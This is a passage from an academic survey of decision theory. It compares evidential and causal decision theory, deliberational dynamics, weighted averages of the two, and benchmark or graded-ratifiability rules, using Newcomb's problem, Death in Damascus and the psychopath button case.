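| y | x | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Probability of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 800,000 | 201,000 | falls |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 | falls |
| 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | stands still |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | rises |

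An agent who starts with the first row initially becomes more confident that she will take one box. At y = 0.4995 the two acts have equal value. Skyrms's agent would stop there, but in the new model the gap keeps shrinking. Once y exceeds 0.4995, two-boxing looks better and p rises towards 1.

The process can't settle anywhere else. As long as x and y differ, they keep moving. Once they are equal, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so p keeps rising until she is certain of two-boxing. The exception is an agent who follows a rule like Bayesian dynamics and began certain of one-boxing. The same reasoning applies if the agent initially believes the predictor is infallible, with x = 1 and y = 0. One-boxing then starts with the higher value, so p falls at first. Huttegger's text has this inequality reversed, but his arrows point in the right direction.

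Huttegger also considers the case where the gap stops shrinking exactly when the two acts are tied. The agent would then be stuck until further thought narrowed the gap a little. He sees no reason why a sophisticated agent should stop thinking at that point, since her act is still correlated with the state and more reflection might turn up something relevant.

The correlation has to fade almost completely, from a gap of 0.6 to less than 0.001, before two-boxing looks better. If each round of reflection halves the gap, this takes ten rounds. An agent who has to decide after nine will take one box, because doing so is still worth about $172 more. The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. If the clear box held $100,000, two-boxing would look better once y exceeded 0.45.

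At the end of this process, the agent is sure that she will take both boxes and yet thinks there is an even chance that the million is there, which is odd if the predictor has a good record. Huttegger replies that this result only comes from requiring x and y to add up to 1, and that without this requirement they can meet at any value. In one version, he stipulates that an agent who is sure she will take both boxes becomes sure that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, a 20% probability of the million would be more natural. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever probability she ends up giving the million, so none of this affects her choice.

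So Skyrms's obstacle depends on his assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of her act. But Huttegger assumes that the gap closes, and two-boxing then follows from dominance. It is still unclear whether self-knowledge weakens the correlation enough to close the gap.

### How well the agent knows herself

Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may face a moderate Newcomb problem because something other than her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she can't quite tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts.

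Huttegger answers that every decision theory has requirements that real people can't fully meet. CDT, for example, requires them to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, and thinks that how well people can follow these versions is a separate question. He adds, borrowing a point from Stalnaker, that an agent can have access to her beliefs without being able to put them into words.

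He concedes, however, that the correlation doesn't always fade. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. In that case, her choice can still be evidence about the forecast after she has finished deliberating, and if the remaining correlation is strong enough, EDT recommends taking one box.

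Huttegger argues that something is wrong with the position of an agent who still treats her act as evidence after full reflection. He says that a person acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she regards as correct. Such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, because she thinks that hidden factors influence her choice and that another person could exploit them. Huttegger concludes that evidential and causal decision theory disagree only when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

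This seems right as a description of the agent, but it isn't much of an answer to Lewis, who was asking about exactly these people. Someone who learns that a predictor has been right about 80% of people very much like her, including many who had thought hard about their decision, has good evidence that she is not fully transparent to herself. It would be irrational for her to ignore that evidence to preserve her integrity. Huttegger points out that a follower of CDT can be in the same position. She takes both boxes anyway, but he remarks that she may then be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

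### Ramsey's thesis and Price's argument

Huttegger's claim covers only agents who act with integrity, but Frank Ramsey held more generally that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to anything in the past. Others can treat it as a sign of what has already happened, and so can she later, but for her now "what we do affects only the probability of the future". If he is right, x and y are equal for anyone who is still choosing, and EDT always recommends two-boxing.

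Huw Price defended EDT with a related argument, which *Egan and Agents* sets out in detail. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Eating chocolate doesn't cause them, but a state that precedes a migraine tends to make people eat chocolate. EDT seems to recommend that Coco abstain, since abstaining would be good news about whether a migraine is coming. Price replied that if Coco abstained for this reason, his wish to avoid bad news would explain the choice, so abstaining would no longer be evidence that he wasn't in the pre-migraine state. Coco should use all his evidence, including what he knows about his own motive, so he needs to know how often people who abstain *in order to avoid the news* are about to have a migraine. He doesn't have that figure, because the statistics about people who abstain include many who simply don't feel like chocolate. Price concluded that Coco should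 ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate because he enjoys it.

This is persuasive about Coco, but *Egan and Agents* points out that it doesn't carry over to Newcomb's original problem. Presumably everyone who takes one box does so for the sake of the good news. The agent therefore shares her motive with the one-boxers in the predictor's record, and she can't dismiss that record as being about other kinds of people.

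The argument may also prove too much in the case of the psychopath button. If Paul refrained to avoid the news that he was a psychopath, he too would lack the figure he needed and would have to ignore the connection between pressing and being a psychopath, so he might press. *Egan and Agents* answers that Paul still knows pressing would probably mean he was a psychopath. He also knows that the button can't kill him if he doesn't press it, whatever his motive. So he can refrain in order to stay alive without relying on statistics about people who refrain.

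### When neither option dominates

Even if the correlation always faded, EDT and CDT would not always agree. Sobel showed this in 1986 with the Popcorn Problem. He is sitting in a theater and wants popcorn, but he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for him to notice, when and only when there is some left. He also believes that he would hardly ever go to the lobby unless the signal had influenced him. Going is therefore a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, and EDT recommends it from the start. As he reflects, he becomes surer that he will go and that there is popcorn. By the time the correlation has faded, he is nearly certain of both, and going still has the higher value. Sobel thinks he should clearly stay in his seat, as CDT advises someone who is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

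Price's argument offers a reply. Someone who goes to the lobby because going would be good news is not going because of the signal. But Sobel also allows the correlation to have a different basis. The manager may be a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only for people he expects to buy it, in which case the motive makes no difference. This version resembles the fairy godmother's cake, and it is less obvious that the moviegoer should stay in his seat, since people who go nearly always get popcorn. Either way, deliberation leads the two theories to different answers. Sobel suspected that the metatickle defense had seemed promising only because everyone was thinking about problems in which the rational act is dominant.

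Saira Khan makes this precise in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, where she applies Huttegger's model to an agent who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

These are equal when s + f = 0.9. The tie therefore depends on the sum of the two conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on their difference, which deliberation shrinks. If s and f move towards each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant, so EDT favors the same act at the end of deliberation as at the start. Khan calls this the shortest path. She finds it more plausible than adjusting one probability to match the other, because both probabilities are initially based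 on the same facts about Death's reliability.

If Death is 99% reliable about either choice, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. Their sum is 1, so the agent becomes certain that she will stay. A causal agent who deliberates ends up undecided. Khan puts her probability of fleeing at 0.474, although these payoffs and this reliability appear to give about 0.449. With either figure, the two theories still disagree after deliberation.

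Other ways of closing the gap can lead to other choices. In the uneven version of Death in Damascus, Death is 60% likely to be in Aleppo if the agent goes there, and 10% likely to be in Aleppo if she goes to Damascus. If she moves both figures to the midpoint, 35%, Aleppo is worth 6.5 and Damascus 3.5. If she keeps the 60% and raises the other figure to match it, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 6. Her final belief about the state didn't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem, but here it determines where she goes, and it's hard to say what she should believe. If she uses the midpoint, she becomes certain that she will go to Aleppo while thinking Death is only 35% likely to be there, although he catches 60% of the people who go there. If she keeps the 60%, she becomes certain that she will go to Damascus while thinking Death is 60% likely to be in Aleppo, although the figure for people who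 go to Damascus is 10%.

Khan derives a general test for decisions with two options and two states. The test compares the beliefs on which the two options are tied with the beliefs on which the act is no evidence about the state. If no beliefs belong to both groups, every way of closing the gap leads to the same choice. If some do, the choice can depend on how the gap is closed. The groups don't overlap in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead once the act is no longer evidence, but they do overlap in Death in Damascus. The test amounts to checking for dominance, because when the act is no evidence about the state, the options are tied at some probability of the state unless one of them is better in both states. Khan mentions Murder Lesion and the psychopath button as further cases in which the choice can depend on how the gap is closed.

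Khan also asks what it would take for an evidential agent to end up exactly where the causal agent does. The two conditional probabilities would have to follow a path other than the shortest one and meet just when the agent's probability of fleeing had the right value. She says that such a reconciliation "appears forced". The evidential agent's firm decision has little advantage over the causal agent's indecision if it depends on an arbitrary choice of how the correlation fades.

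### Equal credences by stipulation

*Egan and Agents* proposes the more direct repair of making the conditional probabilities equal without claiming that deliberation does so. Its argument starts by testing EDT against a fact that the agent's choice is evidence about but doesn't affect, such as whether Coco is in the pre-migraine state, supposing first that the fact holds and then that it doesn't. If Coco is in that state, EDT overrates abstaining, because it treats abstaining as a sign that he isn't. If he isn't in that state, EDT underrates eating chocolate. So he knows in advance that EDT's valuations will include a difference between his options that doesn't exist.

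For this one decision, then, Coco should use *fictive* credences, which are probabilities he doesn't really hold. He should assign the pre-migraine state the same probability for both options, by default the simple average of the two real conditional probabilities. Suppose the state is 90% likely given that he eats chocolate and 20% likely given that he abstains, a migraine has a utility of −100, and the pleasure of chocolate has a utility of 1. Ordinary EDT values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining. With the average of 55% for both options, eating has a value of −54 and abstaining −55, so he eats.

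Using the agent's plain probability of the state would also make the figures equal, but would bring back CDT's advice that Paul press the button. The average does better, as the cases from earlier sections show.

| Case | Shared probability | Resulting values |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 50% that the million is there | Two boxes 501,000, one box 500,000 |
| Uneven Death in Damascus | 35% that Death is in Aleppo | Aleppo 6.5, Damascus 3.5 |
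| The fairy godmother's cake | 35% that the cake is in Aleppo | Damascus 6.5, Aleppo 3.5 |
| The psychopath button | 48% that Paul is a psychopath | Refraining 0, pressing −43 |

These verdicts are attractive, and they don't depend on what the agent expects to do. An evidential theorist may still reject the argument for them. She knows that the state is the same whatever she does, but she doesn't know which state it is, and she will say that EDT only reflects what she would expect given each option. Anyone who calls this misleading is insisting that the state be held fixed while the options are compared, which is the causal theorist's view. *Egan and Agents* admits that its test brings in an aspect of CDT, but maintains that the motive is purely epistemic, since nobody should knowingly let her evidence mislead her.

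The average is also closer to CDT than it looks, because an agent who gives every option the same probability arrives at the same probability for the state. The values in the table are therefore the ones that CDT assigns when she is evenly undecided. With two options, Khan's shortest path also ends at the average. In Newcomb's problem and in Coco's case, using any one probability of the state for every option would have given the same advice, because one option dominates. In the other cases, the advice depends on which probability the agent uses, and *Egan and Agents* deliberately leaves this partly open. For example, it allows Paul to use the higher probability, that of his being a psychopath given that he presses, because underestimating the danger could kill him.

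A simple average also depends on how the agent counts her options. Suppose there are five roads to Aleppo and she treats each as a separate option, with Damascus as the sixth. The average probability that Death is in Aleppo is then (5 × 0.6 + 0.1) / 6, or about 52%. Every road to Aleppo is now worth about 4.8 and Damascus about 5.2, so she should go to Damascus, although the number of roads has no bearing on where Death is waiting.

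## Weighted averages of causal and evidential value

Instead of adjusting the agent's probabilities, one can work out what each option is worth under CDT and under EDT, and then average the two results. Nozick proposed this in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He called the result an option's *decision value*:

DV(A) = Wc · U(A) + We · V(A)

U(A) and V(A) are the causal and evidential expected values of A. The weights Wc and We set how much each theory counts, and the agent should choose the option with the highest decision value. Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, so a single number w is enough:

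DV(A) = (1 − w) · U(A) + w · V(A)

With w = 0 this is CDT, and with w = 1 it is EDT.

Nozick proposed a weighted average because people change their minds about Newcomb's problem when the sum in the clear box changes. Few people would take both boxes if the clear box held only $1, even though two-boxing still dominates. Most would take both if it held $900,000, even though EDT, with a 99% reliable predictor, recommends one-boxing for any sum below $980,000. He concluded that hardly anyone completely trusts either the causal or the evidential argument.

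Decision value reproduces the switch. Let the clear box hold X dollars and the predictor be 80% reliable. CDT then favors two-boxing by X, and EDT favors one-boxing by 600,000 − X. One-boxing has the higher decision value if

w(600,000 − X) > (1 − w)X, or X < 600,000w.

An agent with w = 0.1 takes one box if the clear box holds less than $60,000, and otherwise takes both.

Nozick's full formula has a third term for symbolic value. An act can symbolize something the agent cares about, such as being a cooperative person, without causing it. He kept this term separate because symbolic value doesn't fall in proportion to probability. An act with a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolize the goal at all. The standard cases include no information about what the acts symbolize, so the calculations below omit this term.

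### What the weights measure

The weights could express the agent's uncertainty about which theory is right. MacAskill explores the idea that decision theory should take this uncertainty into account in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), and gives the details in an earlier version of the argument in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). The agent multiplies the value each theory assigns to an option by her credence in that theory and adds the products. If she considers only EDT and CDT, w is her credence in EDT.

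Nozick considered this reading but went further. He thought that CDT and EDT each capture a legitimate kind of reason, and that the weights measure the force of those reasons. Even someone with no doubts about decision theory would therefore have to weigh the two kinds of reason against each other.

MacAskill objects with a case in which the agent plays two Newcomb games at once against a perfect predictor. In the first game, the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the clear box holds a stick of gum. In the second, the clear box holds such a wish, and the opaque box may hold another wish and a stick of gum. EDT recommends one-boxing in both games, and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. MacAskill thinks the agent should one-box in the first and two-box in the second, because any other choice risks a million lives for a stick of gum.

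Both readings of the weights can recommend this choice. If the weights reflect her uncertainty between the two theories, she is hedging, and she knows that neither theory ranks her choice first. On Nozick's reading, her choice is the rational one and both theories are wrong about it. MacAskill finds the first description more accurate. He adds that Nozick can't explain why the weights have the values they do or why one should add the two quantities, whereas someone who is uncertain has credences to use as weights and a familiar reason for taking an expectation. This is a fair complaint, although it isn't obvious how confident one should be in EDT either.

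The two readings of the weights differ most in a case like Joe's, where a career choice is a sign of a heritable disease. Nozick originally dismissed such evidence, but in 1993 he gave it some weight. If the weights measure real reasons and the disease is bad enough, Joe ought to go into athletics, even though this does nothing to protect him. The choice is easier to accept as a hedge, made because Joe isn't sure that EDT is wrong.

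MacAskill thinks our intuitions move in this direction when the stakes rise. In his version of Susan's case, a lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan only slightly wants to smoke, and she turns 35 tomorrow. MacAskill finds it very clear that she shouldn't smoke, even though smoking doesn't cause the fire.

A small doubt that the act has no influence would also explain this. MacAskill replies that he would still one-box if the clear box saved ten thousand children and the opaque box might save a million. But a doubt of just over 1% is enough to favor one-boxing there, and so is a credence in EDT of just over 1%. The two explanations lead to the same calculation, so we can't use a case of this kind to decide between them.

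MacAskill uses hedging to argue for CDT. If one-boxing appeals to people mainly because so much is at stake under EDT, its appeal is weak evidence that EDT is true. He suggests testing this with $10 in the clear box and either $20 or nothing in the opaque one. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is then better by $10 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $10 under CDT. MacAskill, who used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no pull towards one-boxing in this case. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the clear one, which corresponds to a w of about 5%.

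One can also keep both theories without weighting them. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales argues that rational permissibility is an indeterminate notion, and that EDT and CDT are two ways of making it precise. But this alone doesn't explain the switch that interested Nozick. The theories disagree in the same way whether the clear box holds $1 or $500,000, so whether one-boxing is permissible should be equally indeterminate in both cases.

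### The Evidentialist's Wager

Hedging can also favor EDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruistic agent should usually follow EDT even if she is fairly sure that CDT is right. In its main case, the clear box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is 99% reliable. One-boxing has an evidential value of 9.9 lives and two-boxing 1.1, so EDT favors one-boxing by 8.8 lives. CDT favors two-boxing by 1 life. If the agent's credence in EDT is only 1%, she compares 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and takes both boxes. She would switch to one-boxing only if EDT's stakes were more than 11.25 times as large.

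MacAskill and colleagues argue that more is at stake under EDT than under CDT, because in a large universe many other people probably reason as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, this is evidence that they will too, and that more people will get the cure. Those lives count under EDT but not under CDT, because she has no influence on what the others do. If her one-boxing makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to one-box, 1,025 such people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and they consider their own figures conservative.

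The argument requires a common scale for the two theories' stakes. This is a serious obstacle in ethics, where it is unclear how to compare, for example, the wrongness of breaking a promise under one moral theory with the loss of welfare under another. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for EDT and CDT. The two theories disagree about which probabilities to use but agree on how good each outcome is, so both can use the agent's own values.

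A critic may say that this scale is rigged, just as equating total and average utilitarianism in a world with a single person gives the total view far higher stakes in any populous world, so that the average view hardly ever affects a decision. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the scale doesn't always give EDT the higher stakes. In their example, an agent has an evil twin who always makes the same choice as she does and gives his winnings to a harmful cause. His prizes are half the size of hers, so EDT's stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's stay at $10,000.

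But they also think such cases are rare, so in practice the agent's 99% confidence in CDT would almost never affect what she does. They even find that in an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value, one-boxing wins at any credence in EDT above zero. It's hard to call this hedging, since CDT has no effect on her choice unless she is certain of it. A causal theorist could reasonably take this as a reason not to handle uncertainty between decision theories by maximizing an average.

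It is also not settled that one should hedge at all. One could instead follow whichever theory one finds most likely. Someone who is unsure between EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure how to respond to that uncertainty, then unsure how to respond to this second uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

### One weight in three cases

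A small w is enough to recommend one-boxing at the usual stakes. It is easy to check whether the same w gives sensible advice in other cases. The thresholds below are calculated from the tables of conditional values for the three standard cases, not taken from Nozick or MacAskill.

Suppose EDT favors one option by E, and C is the most by which CDT can favor the other, whatever the agent expects to do. If w is the weight on evidential value, the weighted average always favors EDT's option when wE > (1 − w)C, or equivalently when w > C / (C + E).

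| Case | EDT's choice, and its lead (E) | CDT's greatest lead for the other option (C) | Threshold for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, by 599,000 | 1,000 | 1/600, or about 0.0017 |
| Uneven Death in Damascus | Aleppo, by 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Psychopath button | Refraining, by 90 | 4 | 4/94, or about 0.043 |

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's lead is the same at all act probabilities, so the average recommends one-boxing above the threshold and two-boxing below it. In the other two cases, the advice below the threshold depends on what the agent expects to do. If a is her probability of going to Aleppo, the average favors Aleppo by

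3w + (1 − w)(8 − 10a)

With w = 0.2, this is positive until a reaches 0.875, after which the average recommends Damascus. Under CDT alone the switch comes at 0.8, so giving weight to evidential value only delays it. In the original Death in Damascus, the cities are equally dangerous and EDT is indifferent between them, so E is zero and no value of w below 1 makes the advice stable.

The weighted average advises Paul against pressing the button, whatever he expects to do, only if w is above 0.043. It recommends two-boxing only if w is below 0.0017, so at these stakes no single weight does both. If w is exactly 1/600, the highest value that still permits two-boxing, the advice about the button is almost the same as CDT's. The average recommends pressing if Paul is less than about 4.1% likely to press, compared with 4.3% under CDT.

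### Changing the stakes or the weights

Some defenders of averaging will accept one-boxing. With MacAskill's 5%, the agent takes one box for the usual prizes and never presses the button, though the advice she gets about Aleppo remains unstable. This doesn't help someone like Egan, who wanted to keep CDT's verdict about the boxes and change its verdict about the button.

A defender who wants both verdicts can dispute the payoffs. If the clear box holds more than about $25,500, the Newcomb threshold rises above 4/94 (about 0.043), and some weights recommend both two-boxing and refraining. Appealing to the diminishing marginal value of money doesn't help much. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of a million, but treating the $1,000 as worth 1% of the million only raises the threshold to 1/60 (about 0.017).

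Perhaps the figures for Paul understate how bad death would be for him. They imply that he would accept up to a 5% risk of death to be rid of psychopaths, while MacAskill says he wouldn't accept even 1%. Suppose pressing is worth −450 to Paul if he is a psychopath, instead of −95. The threshold for refraining is then about 0.001, low enough to allow two-boxing. But this works only if that value is between about −427 and −495. Below about −495, CDT itself never recommends pressing, because even someone sure to refrain has a 1% chance of being a psychopath. The range is wider if refraining makes Paul surer that he isn't one. Still, any weight that permits two-boxing at the usual stakes is too small to matter in Death in Damascus, where it moves the switch from 0.8 to at most 0.8005.

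Nozick left open whether the weights should vary with the type of decision. For example, the agent could set w to 0 when one option dominates and to 0.5 when none does. She would then take both boxes, refrain from pressing and go to Aleppo, whatever she expected to do.

This gives the desired verdicts, but it makes the weight depend on trivial differences. Suppose taking both boxes adds only $1 when the million is there, and the other payoffs stay the same. Two-boxing still dominates, so w is zero and she takes both. If taking both instead costs her $1 in that case, neither option dominates, so w is 0.5. EDT favors one-boxing by about $599,000, and she takes one box.

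A defender could answer that an option either dominates or it doesn't, so a rule that relies on dominance has to change abruptly somewhere. But this rule also gives up what made the average attractive. Nozick introduced the weights to explain why most people wouldn't take both boxes when the clear box holds only $1. Two-boxing dominates even then, so w is zero and the agent takes both boxes.

If the weights express uncertainty, they can't vary in this way, because an agent's credence in EDT shouldn't depend on which boxes or buttons are in front of her. She can divide the rest of her credence between CDT and other theories, including rules that recommend both two-boxing and refraining. But if all those theories favor two-boxing by $1,000, she must be more than 99.8% sure that EDT is wrong before she takes both boxes.

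## Comparing two options on the supposition that each is chosen

A weighted average combines CDT and EDT after calculating each option's value under both theories. One can also combine them earlier, by taking the probabilities from EDT and the way of comparing outcomes from CDT. For a choice between two options, a rule of this kind recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, going to Aleppo in Death in Damascus, and not pressing the button in the Psychopath Button case, whatever the agent expects to do.

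### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow thinks an agent should count the news that her act would make things better than the alternative would, but not the news that the world is already good.

To separate the two, he compares the options within a single state. If S is the state that actually holds, doing A instead of B changes the value of the outcome by v(A, S) − v(B, S). The agent doesn't know which state holds, so she has to average these differences. With the plain probabilities of the states, the average is

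Σ P(S) · [v(A, S) − v(B, S)] = U(A) − U(B)

Preferring A when this is positive is just CDT in another form. Gallow changes only the weights. He asks how much better than B the agent would expect A to be if she learned that she was choosing A:

Σ P(S | A) · [v(A, S) − v(B, S)] = EV(A | A) − EV(B | A)

Call this the *improvement* of A over B. The improvement of B over A is EV(B | B) − EV(A | B), which uses the beliefs she would have on choosing B. The agent should prefer A to B if

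EV(A | A) − EV(B | A) > EV(B | B) − EV(A | B)

and she should be indifferent if the two sides are equal.

Each side subtracts two values from the same column of the table of conditional values, so anything the two options share in a given state cancels out. Suppose the agent in the uneven Death in Damascus has a brother in Aleppo who will survive only if Death is in Damascus, and she values his life at 10, like her own. Conditional on being chosen, Aleppo is now worth 8 to her and Damascus 10. EDT therefore sends her to Damascus, where she will probably die, because going there is a sign that her brother is safe. Her choice does not affect his survival, so both improvements stay the same.

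The rule is a hybrid because it evaluates each option with the beliefs the agent would have if she chose it, as EDT does, but compares outcomes only within the same state, as CDT does.

### The standard cases

| Case | Recommended option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes: +1,000 | One box: −1,000 |
| Uneven Death in Damascus | Aleppo: −2 | Damascus: −8 |
| Psychopath button | Refraining: −4 | Pressing: −90 |
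| The fairy godmother's cake | Damascus: +8 | Aleppo: +2 |

Each figure is how much better an option is expected to be than its alternative, on the supposition that the option is chosen. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem expects to be $1,000 worse off than if she had taken both, even though she expects to get the million. In Death in Damascus, someone who chooses either city expects that she would have done better in the other, and the expected difference is much larger if she chooses Damascus.

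The agent's act probabilities don't affect the result because each improvement is calculated on the supposition that she has made a particular choice. CDT uses those probabilities to average across the columns of the table, but this rule doesn't take that average. An agent who is 90% sure that she will go to Aleppo gets the same −2 and −8 as one who is 10% sure.

Moving the terms of the inequality around gives

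EV(A | A) + EV(A | B) > EV(B | A) + EV(B | B)

With two options, the rule is equivalent to adding up each row of the table and comparing the totals. Aleppo gets 4 + 9 = 13 and Damascus gets 6 + 1 = 7. CDT makes the same comparison when the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and so does *Egan and Agents* when it uses the average of the two conditional probabilities for both options. Where CDT's advice changes with the act probabilities, the rule selects the option that CDT recommends over the larger part of their range.

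This makes the rule closer to CDT than it first appears. It also reintroduces the 9, which is what Aleppo would be worth to someone who is going to Damascus, and it was hard to see why that should count in favor of Aleppo. Gallow can answer that the 9 now measures what the agent would expect to lose by going to Damascus, so it counts against Damascus. This is a better reason for including the 9, though the arithmetic is the same.

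The rule's advice can also change when the conditional probabilities change. On Joyce's initial figures for Murder Lesion, shooting is worth −5 given that the agent shoots and 7.5 given that she refrains. The improvements are −5 for shooting and −7.5 for refraining, so the rule recommends shooting, which is the advice Egan objected to. If she updates under constraint, as Joyce prefers, the two values of shooting end up at −7.5 and 5, and the rule recommends refraining. So deliberation can still affect the advice if it changes what her choice is evidence of.

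### Wedgwood's benchmarks

Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), reached the same rule from a different starting point. He wanted a theory that stays close to CDT but tells Paul not to press the button. In the scene from *The Lord of the Rings* behind his title, Frodo wishes that the troubles of his time had come in some other age, and Gandalf replies that people can't decide that and only have to decide what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood takes this "time" to be the state. An agent may wish for a better state, but to choose well she only needs to know how her options compare in the state she is actually in. Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, calls this Gandalf's principle.

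Wedgwood points out that CDT already satisfies the principle. If both options become better by the same amount in one state, CDT's ranking of them doesn't change, but EDT's can, as it does when the traveler has a brother in Aleppo.

Wedgwood argues for using conditional probabilities by analogy with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and a person's evidence may even make it virtually certain. She still shouldn't believe it, because if she did, it would be false. Wedgwood concludes that a person's belief in a proposition should depend on its probability given that she believes it. He thinks the same applies to choices, so an agent should evaluate each option by what is probable given that she chooses it.

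The comparison is weaker than it looks, because believing the sentence makes it false, whereas going to Aleppo doesn't cause Death to be there. A causal theorist can accept everything Wedgwood says about the belief and reply that it only shows that one should take account of what one's own attitudes cause.

To apply both ideas, Wedgwood gives each state a *benchmark*, b(S), and scores an option by how far it is expected to exceed the benchmark:

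Score of A = Σ P(S | A) · [v(A, S) − b(S)]

With two options, he sets the benchmark halfway between their values in that state. Each option's value is then above or below the benchmark by half the difference between the two values, so its score is half its improvement. He notes that this is equivalent to a measure of regret and rejoicing that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982.

The benchmark shows Gallow's distinction, because EV(A | A) equals the benchmark the agent would expect on choosing A plus the score of A.

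| Option | EV(A \| A) | Expected benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 800,000 | 800,500 | −500 |
| Two boxes | 201,000 | 200,500 | +500 |
| Aleppo | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Refraining | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Pressing | −90 | −45 | −45 |

EDT ranks options by EV(A | A), and Wedgwood ranks them by their scores. One-boxing's advantage comes entirely from the benchmark, which the agent can't affect. In Death in Damascus, the benchmark is 5 wherever Death is, because one city is always safe and the other deadly, so the difference between the expected values of 4 and 1 comes entirely from the scores. Someone can therefore reject EDT's advice about the boxes and agree with its advice about the cities.

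Wedgwood's rule agrees with CDT whenever the choice is no evidence about the state. It also agrees whenever one of two options dominates the other, because the option that is better in every state has a positive score and the other has a negative one, whatever the probabilities are.

The benchmark could instead be the value of the best option in each state, so that the score measures expected regret, or the value of the worst, so that it measures what Wedgwood calls relief. He rejects both as too extreme. Suppose Paul's choice is a practically perfect sign of whether he is a psychopath. Whichever option he chooses is then the worse one, so neither provides any relief and both score equally on the relief benchmark, even though pressing is worse by a much larger margin. Expected regret has the same defect in self-reinforcing decisions with a practically perfect predictor. Whichever option the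 agent chooses is then the better one, so she expects no regret either way, even if one option is better by a little and the other by a lot.

### Degrees of ratifiability

David James Barnett gave the idea a third form in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022). An option can only pass or fail Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, so the test can't distinguish Aleppo from Damascus, which both fail. Barnett treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. Aleppo falls short of ratifiability by 2 and Damascus by 8, so the agent should prefer Aleppo.

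When both options fail the test, the shortfall is the improvement with its sign reversed, so Barnett's ranking must match Gallow's. The rankings also match when only one option passes. In the cake case both cities pass, Damascus by 8 and Aleppo by 2. If only shortfalls counted, the agent could go to either city. But according to Gallow, Barnett agrees with him about every choice between two options, so Barnett must also give an option credit for passing by a wide margin.

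Gallow also credits Barnett with showing that Wedgwood's rule gives the same results if the benchmark is the average of the two values. So for two options, the three theories differ only in how they explain the rule. Their recommendations diverge when there is a third option.

### Large prizes on the other side

EDT gives the same advice as the rule in Death in Damascus and the original button case, so neither case tests the rule against EDT. Wedgwood has a case in which the two disagree and neither option dominates. In it, Alice, a practically infallible predictor, offers the agent a choice between two boxes.

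| | Alice predicted left | Alice predicted right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take the right box | $120 | $500 |

EDT recommends the right box, which brings $500, over the left, which brings $100. The comparative rule recommends the left box, because someone who takes it expects to be $20 worse off than she could have been, while someone who takes the right box expects to be $500 worse off. Wedgwood finds this recommendation acceptable and thinks taking the right box would be managing the news. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

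Their doubts are reasonable. A two-boxer who is poorer than the one-boxers can at least say that she took the better option. Someone who takes the left box can't say this, since she believes the right one contained $20 more. Her only defense is that taking the right box would have been a bigger mistake, but she didn't take the right box.

*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* raises a similar objection using the button case, again with a practically perfect correlation. Death is worth −90 to Paul, and killing the psychopaths when he isn't one of them is worth 100 rather than 10. Pressing now has an improvement of −90 and refraining −100, so the rule recommends pressing. But if pressing seemed wrong in the original case because it was practically certain to kill Paul, that reason still applies. With the probabilities used for Paul earlier, and death at −95, the rule recommends pressing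 when killing the psychopaths is worth more than about 88.

A defender could point out that this Paul cares a great deal about killing psychopaths, since he would accept up to a 52% risk of death to do it. If he refrains, he expects to have given up something he values highly, which makes the advice to press a little less strange. But someone who would accept an even chance of death can still refuse near-certain death, which is what Paul faces if he presses. The rule gives the intuitive answer in Egan's version partly because Paul places only a small value on killing psychopaths there.

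### Knowing that an option is best

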